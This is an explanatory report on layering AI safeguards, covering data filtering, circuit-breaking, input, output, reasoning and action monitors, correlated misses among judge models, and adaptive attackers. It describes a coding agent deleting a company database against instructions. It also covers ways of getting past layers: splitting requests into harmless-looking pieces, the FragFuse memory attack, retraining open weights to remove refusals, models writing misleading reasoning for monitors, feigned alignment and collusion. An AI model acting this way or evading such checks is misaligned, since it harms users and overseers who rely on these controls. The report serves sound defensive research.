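If the plant still tests each of the two valves once a year but staggers the tests by six months, the PFD with a 10% beta factor falls from 9.6 × 10⁻⁴ to about 4.9 × 10⁻⁴. A shared failure now lasts at most six months before a test finds one of the failed valves, and repairing that valve restores the shutdown. A technician who leaves one valve wrongly adjusted is also less likely to do the same to the other, because the two are no longer tested on the same day. The IEC checklist also gives credit for letting automatic checks run on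 one channel after maintenance before anyone starts work on the next.

None of these remedies deals with a mistake in what the layers are supposed to do, and all of them are designed for accidents, not for an attacker looking for something that defeats every layer. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make their designs different, but search for ways components could fail together and change the design to prevent them. Knight and Leveson thought software might need an equivalent method, but expected it would not be simple.

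## Which safety layers do AI developers use?

AI developers place safeguards at every stage of a model's development and use, from selecting its training data to investigating misuse after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists 17 kinds of technical safeguard and a weakness of each.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent running on the developer's own computers how to make a virus spread more easily, and tells it to order the materials. Developers differ in which safety layers they use and how much they disclose, but such a request could meet all of the following layers.

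| Layer | What it has access to | What it can stop | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Documents, before training | The model learning specialised knowledge | A filter that recognises the right documents, and nobody supplying the knowledge later |
| Safety training | The conversation | Harmful answers and actions, through refusal | Training examples that carry over to this request |
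| Input classifier | The user's message | The request, before the model answers | Harm that shows in the text |
| Reasoning monitor | The model's written reasoning | A harmful plan, before the agent acts on it | Reasoning that reflects what the agent will do |
| Action monitor | Each proposed action | The order for materials | Software that holds the action until the check is finished |
| Output classifier | The model's answer | The answer, before the user reads it | Harm that shows in the text |
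| Account and access limits | The user's identity and history | Repeated attempts, or any use of sensitive functions | Reliable identification |
| Human review | Cases that other layers flag | Whatever the reviewer has authority to block | Time, expertise and good flags |
| Incident response | Logs and outside reports | Further harm | Someone noticing, and continued control of the model |

### How the layers act on the request

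Data filtering and safety training take place before the user types anything. Filtering removes documents from the training data, such as those about modifying viruses, so that the model never learns their contents. According to the 2026 report, this seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering is expensive at scale, and filters make mistakes because the same document may be harmful in one context and useful in another. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for safety, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they evaluated the result.

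In safety training, people usually rate the model's answers, and an automatic process then adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters reward refusals of requests about dangerous viruses, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. But raters also tend to reward agreement, so the same process can produce a model that flatters its users. Developers often add adversarial training, which uses examples of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's refusals).

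When the request arrives, an input classifier scores it. This classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model. An output classifier scores the answer. The 2026 report describes such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. For example, a user can split a dangerous project into questions that look harmless on their own, and a classifier that receives one message at a time is unlikely to recognise the project.

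Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor can search this text for signs of trouble, such as a plan to disguise what the order is for. The reasoning does not always predict what the model will do, and training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to write misleading reasoning. Researchers are also developing monitors that examine the model's internal computations, but these are not yet reliable either. An action monitor checks the order itself, regardless of the reasoning. Developers can also limit which tools an agent may use.

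Account monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single message shows. If a user has asked thirty related questions in a week, the developer can close the account, or allow only verified users to ask about certain subjects. The user may open another account, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers who are testing the model's safety. A human reviewer can consider the context of a flagged case, but people work slowly and tend to accept a machine's recommendation, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

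Incident response begins when all the earlier layers have failed. The developer may block the user, correct a classifier, withdraw the model or warn the authorities. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes serious-incident reporting for the most advanced models. Some layers may also be outside the developer's control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review, counts controls on the materials needed for an attack as part of defence in depth. For example, a supplier that checks its customers could still refuse an attacker's order.

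The monitors are useful only if something acts on their alarms. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, safeguards form a safety architecture only if an alarm reaches a part of the system with the authority to intervene in time. If the action monitor raises its alarm ten minutes after the agent has sent the order, the alarm is too late to stop the order and can only help with incident response.

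Most of the layers in the table no longer apply once a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. Anyone can then run the model without classifiers, monitors or accounts, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Only data filtering and safety training remain, and anyone can train the model further to remove its refusals. Researchers have therefore worked on making safeguards inside a model harder to remove.

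### What developers and official reports claim

Official support for defence in depth is cautious. The 2026 report concludes that several layers "may be needed" to prevent certain harms because individual safeguards have limitations. Its example is a safety-trained model combined with input filters, output filters and content monitors. The report cites a large body of research on the weaknesses of single safeguards, but says there is limited evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses. Attacks on safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate.

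The 2025 edition said that "multiple independent and overlapping layers" may be advisable, which recommends independence but doesn't establish that existing layers are independent. It also warned that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough by itself because it concentrates on accidents and malfunctions. That is a fair criticism of failure rates borrowed from engineering, but it describes the principle too narrowly. Armies first used defence in depth against opponents, and AI developers now use it mainly against misuse.

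*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update the same project published that November, makes a stronger case for layering. It includes a Swiss-cheese diagram and states that layering flawed techniques "can offer much stronger protection". Like Reason's diagram from 2000, it has no way to show a single cause making several layers fail.

OpenAI endorses defence in depth in its post *How we think about safety and alignment*, and Google DeepMind does so in a 2025 paper on its technical approach to safety. The principle assumes that safety layers fail under different conditions, but Dung and Mai, who cite both documents, knew of no earlier study devoted to whether this is true of AI safety techniques.

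### An experiment with two layers in one model

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether two safeguards inside one model would protect it better than either alone. They trained several language models from scratch so that they could change the training data and keep everything else the same. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

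Their first safeguard was data filtering. They compiled 6,178 technical terms from papers on hazardous biology, and the strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more of them. It took out 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in a final batch that contained more science. In one test, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

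The second safeguard, circuit-breaking, trains the model further after its main training, so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity while ordinary text produces the same activity as before. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal activity to bring out the unwanted behaviour and then train the model to avoid it.

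The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original question set, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format that scored each answer separately and never showed the model all the options together. Guessing gives about 25% in either format, so a good safeguard should bring the score down to that level.

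EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page that accompanies the published models, gives their scores when nobody is attacking them.

| Safeguards | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average on four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict filtering | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit-breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit-breaking with adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
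| Strict filtering and circuit-breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Strict filtering and circuit-breaking with adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

These scores give little reason to use both safeguards. Circuit-breaking with adversarial training already brings the model's scores close to what it would get by guessing, and adding the filter changes them by less than half a percentage point. Adding the filter to plain circuit-breaking helps more, but that combination has the worst general performance in the table, 3.5 points below the unprotected model.

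The advantage of combining them appears when someone attacks the model.

| Attack | Filtering alone | Filtering with circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Put 16 solved questions in front of the real one | Better than no safeguard, but weaker than circuit-breaking | Resists |
| Disturb the model's internal activity | Resists in one question format, but not in multiple choice | More resistant |
| Train the model further on hazardous biology papers | Resists for 10,000 training steps | Perhaps slightly more resistant |
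| Supply a text that contains the answer | Fails | Resists |
| Train the model further, then supply the text | Fails | Fails |

Filtering and circuit-breaking each cover a weakness in the other. Filtering leaves the model without certain facts, but the model will still use them if someone pastes them into the prompt. Circuit-breaking interferes with that use. On its own, though, circuit-breaking hides knowledge that the model still has, and further training can bring that knowledge back. Even training on ordinary encyclopedia articles soon undid circuit-breaking, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

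The combined attack defeats both safeguards, and it is realistic because anyone who has the weights and can train the model further can also paste in a text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, and their own training attacks took about 17 hours on two processors. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good data, since building the question set and its collection of papers cost more than $200,000. They also point out that an attacker who can already find the right text may gain little from having a model read it.

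As a third measure, they trained models on deliberately false biology. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. Designers therefore can't assume that adding a layer is harmless.

The experiment is good evidence that two safeguards can complement each other, but it covers one subject and one size of model. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and multiple-choice questions measure knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project. Filtering may also work only for knowledge, since a model can be abusive without knowing any particular fact. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, trained on data filtered for harmful and toxic text, and found that they were not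 consistently more resistant to further training.

### Does one model count as one layer?

Nathalie Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, would not accept this experiment as an example of defence in depth. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) compares a language model to a doughnut whose hole stands for its random errors, its vulnerability to jailbreaks and its unreliable obedience to instructions. Safety training and similar methods can shrink the hole, but no known method closes it. However much a developer improves the language model, it is still only one slice in the Swiss-cheese model, and the system needs other safeguards around it.

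Baracaldo is especially critical of developers who write a rule into the model's instructions and treat it as a safeguard. In one of her examples, a coding agent deleted a company's working database despite clear instructions not to change anything. A written rule may guide a model, but it offers no protection when the model doesn't follow it. She also advises against using a model to guard itself, since a jailbreak that works on the model may work on the guard too.

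Dung and Mai's analysis supports part of her objection. They considered which of seven conditions could make each of seven AI safety techniques fail. RLHF shared almost all of its weaknesses with two related methods, one that replaces human raters with an AI system and one that trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer turned out to be no easier than producing it. A developer who used all three would therefore have few separate protections. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It rests on theoretical judgments, and they didn't test the techniques together.

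The same analysis partly answers Baracaldo. Circuit-breaking is one of several techniques that work on a model's internal activity, and Dung and Mai found that this family avoids five of the seven conditions. It shares only two with RLHF, although both act on the same model. O'Brien and colleagues' results are stronger evidence because they come from actual attacks. A text containing the answer defeated filtering alone more easily than it defeated filtering and circuit-breaking together. If the two were a single layer, it should have defeated both setups equally easily. A safeguard's location therefore doesn't determine whether it adds protection.

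Placing a guard outside the model doesn't make it independent either. Baracaldo describes FragFuse, an attack that breaks a forbidden instruction into pieces and hides them among harmless material in an agent's long-term memory. It got past three guard systems that relied on language models. A developer who had counted each guard as an independent layer would have overestimated the protection against this attack.

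*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. This independence is a better basis for counting safety layers. Filtering and circuit-breaking work differently, but they protect the same model, and neither has authority over what happens after the model produces a harmful answer. A check outside the model that blocks every attempt to delete a database has that authority, and jailbreaking the model does not change the check's rule.

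Process engineers already deal with this by crediting a layer in some accident scenarios and not others. By the same approach, filtering and circuit-breaking deserve some separate credit against a user who can only send prompts, because circuit-breaking stops attacks that filtering does not. The experiment gives no grounds for crediting either against someone who has the weights and combines further training with a supplied text. Baracaldo's rule of one model, one layer is stricter than the evidence requires, but sensible as a starting point for a developer who has not tested which attacks defeat several safeguards at once.

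## Do AI safety layers miss the same cases?

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) counted the joint misses of layers that check an AI agent's actions before software carries them out. Yang found only one earlier study that had measured correlated failures in a stack of AI safeguards, so the evidence is new and limited.

The test used 1,119 actions that an agent might attempt with its tools, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. A safeguard should block 560 of them, allow 379 and only warn about the other 180. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results show how the layers perform on these collections, not against a determined attacker.

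One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a pattern in the text of an action. A rule might match any command that deletes everything in a folder. The other four layers were the judge models Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Every layer could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang removed the written description of each action before the judges saw the action, because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

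### A second judge or a set of rules

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. They both missed 29 of the actions (5.2%), compared with about 6 (1.1%) expected if their errors were independent. When one of these judges missed an action, the other had about an even chance of missing it too.

The rules missed 13.4% of the actions, more than Haiku did, but they worked better alongside Opus. If their errors had been independent, the rules and Opus would both have missed 1.4% of the actions, or about 8. They both missed 7, or 1.3%. Replacing Haiku with the less accurate rules therefore cut the number of dangerous actions that got through by three quarters.

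The other pairs followed the same pattern. All six pairs of judges had clearly correlated errors, with a median φ of 0.34. For the four pairs that combined the rules with one judge, the median φ was almost exactly zero.

A likely explanation is that rules and judges depend on different things. A rule responds to exact wording, so it can miss a dangerous command in an unfamiliar form, even if any judge would recognise what the command does. A rule might also catch a command that gets past every judge because it looks like routine maintenance. Yang didn't test this explanation directly, but did look into why the judges failed together.

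The judges may miss the same actions because some actions are hard for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs. Yang scored each action's difficulty by the share of other layers that missed it. Difficulty accounted for between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on which layers went into the score and how Yang counted requests for review. That range is too wide to show whether the judges also share a more specific weakness. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a stack of jailbreak defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and had the same trouble separating the two causes.

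Yang also checked whether disguised commands, such as encoded ones, fooled several judges at once. Both judges in a pair missed disguised commands less often than other dangerous actions. The test included very few joint misses, so it can rule out only that disguise makes them much more common.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang converts a joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harmful cases, if each had the average miss rate of the real layers. Let g be that average, calculated as a geometric mean, so that for two layers g = √(p₁p₂). A stack of n independent layers with miss rate g would have a joint miss rate of gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed joint miss rate P and solving for n gives

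n = ln P / ln g.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and P is 0.052, so

n = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3.

The developer runs two judges but gets the protection of about 1.3 independent ones.

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Observed joint rate | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.32 |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 2.06 |

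A value slightly above 2 means the pair had slightly fewer joint misses than independence predicts. With only 7 joint misses, the shortfall could easily be chance. Yang's 95% interval is 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and Opus, and 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges. The intervals don't overlap, so it is fairly certain that the two pairs differ, though their exact values are uncertain.

A result above 1 does not always mean that the second layer helps. In the earlier pair, with miss rates of 1% and 10%, the second layer caught nothing that the first missed, but the formula still gives 1.33 because the average miss rate is higher than the better layer's. Yang therefore reports the lowest value each stack could have, given its layers' separate miss rates. This minimum is 1.00 for Haiku and Opus and 1.06 for the rules and Opus, so neither result in the table comes from unequal miss rates.

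The measure also doesn't show whether a stack is good enough to use. Two independent layers that each miss 90% of cases count as two full layers, yet together they still miss 81%.

### When a judge asks for a person

In the figures so far, an action counts as stopped if a layer sent it for review. This is reasonable if a competent person is waiting to decide. If nobody is, the review request gives no protection and is more accurately counted as a miss.

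Whether review counts as a stop matters because the layers differed greatly in how often they sent actions for review. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, the other judges between 2 and 17, and the rules 3. If review counts as a stop, GPT-5.5 has a miss rate of 1.4% and is by far the best judge. If it doesn't, its miss rate is 9.8%, similar to those of Opus and Haiku.

| Stack | Joint misses if review counts as a stop | Equivalent layers | Joint misses if it does not | Equivalent layers |
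|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 1.40 | 27 | 1.34 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1.80 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

If sending an action to review counts as stopping it, Opus paired with GPT-5.5 lets through 6 actions and Opus paired with the rules lets through 7, so a developer choosing between them would see little difference. Without a reviewer, the pair with GPT-5.5 lets through 27, while the pair with the rules still lets through 7. In that case, the rules combined with any single judge let through fewer actions than all four judges together.

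Yang lists five conclusions as reversing with the counting method, and counting review as a stop favoured GPT-5.5 each time. It made GPT-5.5 look more accurate than the other judges, less correlated with them, and more useful as a fourth judge. It also exaggerated the benefit of combining judges from different companies and hid part of the rules' advantage over a second judge. Some of these conclusions only weakened. For example, the number of extra dangerous actions that GPT-5.5 caught as a fourth judge fell from 21 to 13 when review no longer counted as a stop.

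Neither method is correct for every system. Human reviewers might approve some of the dangerous actions sent to them, so the true number of misses in a system with reviewers probably lies between the two counts. Yang had no data on human reviewers, and recommends reporting both counts whenever a layer can pass the decision to someone else.

### What a layer adds to the others

Developers usually publish a safeguard's accuracy when tested alone, but Yang's results show that this can be a poor guide to how much the safeguard adds to a stack. If review counts as a miss, the three Claude judges together let through 32 dangerous actions. GPT-5.5 caught 13 of these and the rules caught 28, even though the rules alone missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and GPT-5.5 alone missed only 9.8%.

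Improving one layer can also fail to improve the whole stack. Yang added rules for cloud services, which reduced the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when combined with any three of the four judges, the improved rules caught no more dangerous actions than the old ones had. Nearly all the newly caught actions came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. By contrast, a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions, caught two or three that each group of three judges had missed.

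Better rules can still help. The cloud rules caught fewer than 20 dangerous actions that the original rules had missed, but another set might have covered the judges' weak points. Even so, this one example shows that a developer can't infer a layer's contribution from its own miss rate. The developer has to test the new layer on the cases the rest of the stack lets through and count how many it catches.

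### Why the rules' independence remains unproven

Failing to detect a correlation doesn't show that there isn't one, so Yang ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a correlation large enough to matter. The test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that one layer misses an action when the other has missed it, divided by the odds when the other has caught it. A value of 1 means independence. Yang decided in advance to treat any value between 0.5 and 2 as close enough to independence.

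None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed the first test. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the data were compatible with values from 0.31 to 10. All four pairs passed a second, looser test, but so did a pair of judges whose errors were plainly correlated, so Yang rejected that test as meaningless. The study supports the claim that rules and judges overlap much less than judges do with each other, but it doesn't establish the independence needed to multiply their miss rates.

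The actions are another reason for caution. They came from three collections belonging to AgentTrust, the project that also produced the rules, and Yang wrote the project's earlier reports. The developers had tuned the rules on the first collection and added a rule after the second showed that one was missing. The rules missed only about 6% of dangerous actions in each of these two collections. On the third, which covered cloud services and other subjects the rules were not written for, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of its partner, it will let through about half of what its partner misses.

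Yang also tested the rules and the three Claude judges on RedCode, another team's collection of risky programs. Of the 558 programs that every judge assessed, the rules missed 77% and the judges missed between 60% and 73%, counting a warning or a request for review as a miss. Mixing rules and judges had less of an advantage here. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs with rules scored between 0.43 and 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored lower on both, at 0.11 to 0.19 on RedCode and 0.08 to 0.33 on Yang's collections. Multiplying the rules' miss rate by a judge's would have underestimated how often both missed the same RedCode program.

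The main comparison held under several changes to the test. Yang repeated it with fixed versions of the Claude models, because the provider had supplied an unrequested version of Opus for part of the first test. Individual miss rates changed a good deal, but when review was counted as a miss, pairs of judges were still worth only 1.20 to 1.37 layers, while a judge with the rules was worth 1.88 to 2.18. This evidence comes from one preprint by one author, which used a single set of rules to represent all fixed safeguards. Other kinds, such as a strict limit on which files an agent can open, might behave differently.

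### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

Using judges from two companies to make them more independent brought no clear advantage in Yang's study. When requests for review earned no credit, pairs that included GPT-5.5 were worth 1.34 to 1.44 layers, slightly more than the 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. But Yang collected the GPT-5.5 verdicts differently and kept poorer records of them. Pairing a DeepSeek judge, whose records were complete, with each of the other four judges gave only 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

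Earlier research on far more models supports the same conclusion. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if wrong answers were random |
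|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Sharing a developer explained little of this agreement. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often on Helm and about 7 points more on Hugging Face. More accurate models agreed more often, even when their developers and designs differed. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

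Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models answered wrongly, and measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer. The percentages therefore don't show how often both models fail on the same question. Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is nearly right. A safeguard that can only allow or block has just one way to miss a dangerous action, so two such safeguards that both missed it would always agree, and this measure would be 100%. The results are better read as evidence that models from different companies have learned similar misconceptions.

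Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). The measure counts only agreement beyond this level, as a share of the most there could be. If the two models in fact matched on 91% of questions, the simplest version would give

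(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel and colleagues' full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives every option. They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty did not seem to explain the trend.

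Similarity also affected how models judged one another. Nine models judged whether other models' written answers were correct, without seeing the right answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge resembles other good models and should mark them highly. After Goel and colleagues allowed for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and the Qwen model 41%.

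Kim and colleagues observed how this can happen. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. It is therefore least able to catch the errors it shares with the model it checks. Neither study tested dangerous requests, and Goel and colleagues point out that the correlation they found does not establish that similarity causes the favourable marks.

Adding more judges helps less and less when their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average φ between their errors was 0.39, close to the median of 0.34 for Yang's judges. Kohli used a standard statistical formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth:

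k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

The result can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however many judges join such a panel. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Voters with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%.

Any one layer in a stack of safeguards can usually block an action, so how often all nine models were wrong matters more than how often the majority was. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. By Yang's measure, the nine models were worth about 2.6 layers. Some of these errors may be defensible, since Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and people often disagree about such sentences.

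Language models also share errors when they write programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, varying the agent, the model and the programming language. Many programs failed on the same inputs, often where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Voting still helped. Over a million inputs, a single program failed 387 times on average and a group of three failed 131 times, a threefold improvement, compared with about seventeenfold for the students' programs in 1986.

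Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests why switching to a model from another company achieves so little. Two models can share training data, an ancestor model, training methods, surrounding software, a way of checking and a standard to check against. Switching companies mainly changes the training methods. Both companies have probably trained on much of the same public text and code, so both models may have learned to treat the same things as normal. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof isn't learned from that text, but it covers only the faults it was designed for.

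Ghanem argues that a layer can be independent only in relation to another layer. He suggests testing a checker on flaws that a particular model produced and on comparable flaws from elsewhere. If the checker misses 20% of the model's own flaws but only 10% of the others, the ratio is 2, and the checker's errors are correlated with the model's. He has not yet measured this ratio.

### Shared weaknesses in alignment techniques

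Some layers are hard to compare by counting misses because the failures they are meant to prevent have not happened yet. The main example is alignment techniques, which are methods for making a model's behaviour match what people intend. Dung and Mai therefore reasoned about which conditions could defeat each of seven of these techniques.

Three of the seven approaches are closely related: RLHF, training on AI feedback, and weak-to-strong training, which uses a weaker supervisor's judgments. The other four work differently. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge. Representation engineering, which includes circuit-breaking, changes a model's internal activity. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and a stronger system learns from the combined result.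 Scientist AI is a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts events without pursuing goals of its own.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers are willing or able to pay | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
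| Models learn early in training to feign good behaviour | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | RLHF, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
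| Lessons from safety training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

RLHF and its two relatives are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, but they share five of the seven conditions. Iterated amplification and Scientist AI avoid most of the conditions but would cost far more, and nobody has built a leading model with either.

Dung and Mai infer that the risk of an AI catastrophe may be much higher than one would expect from the number of available techniques. They would often fund research on a technique that fails under unusual conditions before research on a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Debate and representation engineering look like a promising pair because only the last condition in the table could defeat both. It is still unknown whether debate works in practice or whether it can be added to current training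 methods.

The table's entries are judgments, and some are doubtful. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from feigned good behaviour and collusion, but write in their text that it may be prone to both. They also call sudden jumps in ability a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but leave the matter open in the table. If the text is right, the two techniques with the fewest weaknesses in the table share more weaknesses with the others than the table shows.

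A larger problem is that the table gives no probabilities. Dung and Mai count a condition as a weakness if it creates a non-negligible chance of failure, which might be 2% for one technique and 90% for another. So two techniques can share a condition but not usually fail together under it. Dung and Mai also set aside conditions specific to one kind of technique, such as people finding falsehoods easier to believe than truths in a debate. That is sensible when looking for common causes, but it makes the techniques look more alike than a full list of weaknesses would. The analysis also leaves out monitors, filters and limits on what an agent can do, so it can't show how far those layers would make up for failed alignment.

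It is most useful for suggesting which combinations to test, as the IEC's checklist for common causes does for hardware. Tests may show that two techniques designed to complement each other don't. In one case that Goel and colleagues mention, researchers had proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, as an addition to training the model to refuse. Later work found that the two had much the same effect.

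## Do layers hold against an attacker who adapts?

Yang's tests used dangerous actions that nobody had adapted to get past the layers. A real attacker can change a failed attempt and try again, or search for a weakness that several layers share.

A layer's miss rate depends on the attacker as well as the layer. In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a filter that blocked every prompt from one automated attack and none of the 100 prompts from another, with no change to the filter or its settings.

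### Can probability describe a deliberate attack?

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability applies to security, though some security specialists reject it because attackers act deliberately. They compare this to an older objection that probability doesn't apply to software because its failures are systematic. The owner of a faulty program still doesn't know when it will fail, and the owner of a network is just as uncertain about when a new kind of break-in will succeed.

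We often can't estimate the probability by counting past events. A company may have many records of petty vandalism and none of an attack by a hostile government, so the figure has to express an expert's degree of belief. Littlewood and Strigini think such figures are still useful for comparing designs, because one design may be better across a wide range of guesses. They also point out that an attacker who finds a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it. The time before the first break-in is then a poor guide to how quickly the next ones will follow.

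One of their examples is the internet's 13 root servers, which help computers find each other's addresses. Engineers intended any one of them to be able to keep the service going alone. How much the other 12 help depends on the threat.

| Threat | Effect of having 13 servers |
|---|---|
| Unrelated fires, floods and hardware faults | The chance of losing all 13 is negligible |
| Physical attacks on the buildings | The attacker needs close to 13 times the effort |
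| A flood of traffic from computers the attacker has hijacked | An attack that disables one server may disable them all |
| Guessing a different strong password for each server | The attacker needs 13 times the effort |
| A hidden way in that exists on every server | The attacker needs almost no extra effort |
| Corrupting one server so that it subverts the others | The attacker needs to break into only one of the 13 |

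In the last case, extra servers make the system weaker, because the attacker can start with whichever is easiest to enter.

Designers who know their layers' weaknesses can use what Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity, making each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others. To do this, they need to know how often each layer misses each type of attack.

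| Type of attack | Share of past attacks | Detector A misses | Detector B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 95% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| Rare | 5% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| All past attacks | 100% | 7.75% | 7.25% | 1.7% |

Multiplying the overall miss rates gives a joint rate of about 0.6%, but the actual rate is 1.7% because both detectors are weak against the rare type. The attackers also control the shares in the second column. Once they learn that the rare attack works more often, they can stop using the common one, and the joint miss rate rises to 30%. Removing a correlation would not help at that point, because the detectors already fail independently and each is bad at detecting the rare type.

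Against attackers who adapt, a defender should judge the pair by the type of attack it misses most often. Even if she can't assume that the two detectors' misses are independent within that type, the pair can't miss more than its better detector, which misses 50% here. She can only judge the pair on types of attack that somebody has thought to test. Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of such detectors often gave only averages.

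### What extra layers cost an attacker

In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) calculates how many attempts an attacker needs to get past every layer. If n independent layers each fail with probability p, and each attempt is unrelated to earlier ones, an attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ and the attacker needs about 1/pⁿ attempts on average. Six layers that each fail 10% of the time require a million attempts on average, and a seventh raises this to ten million.

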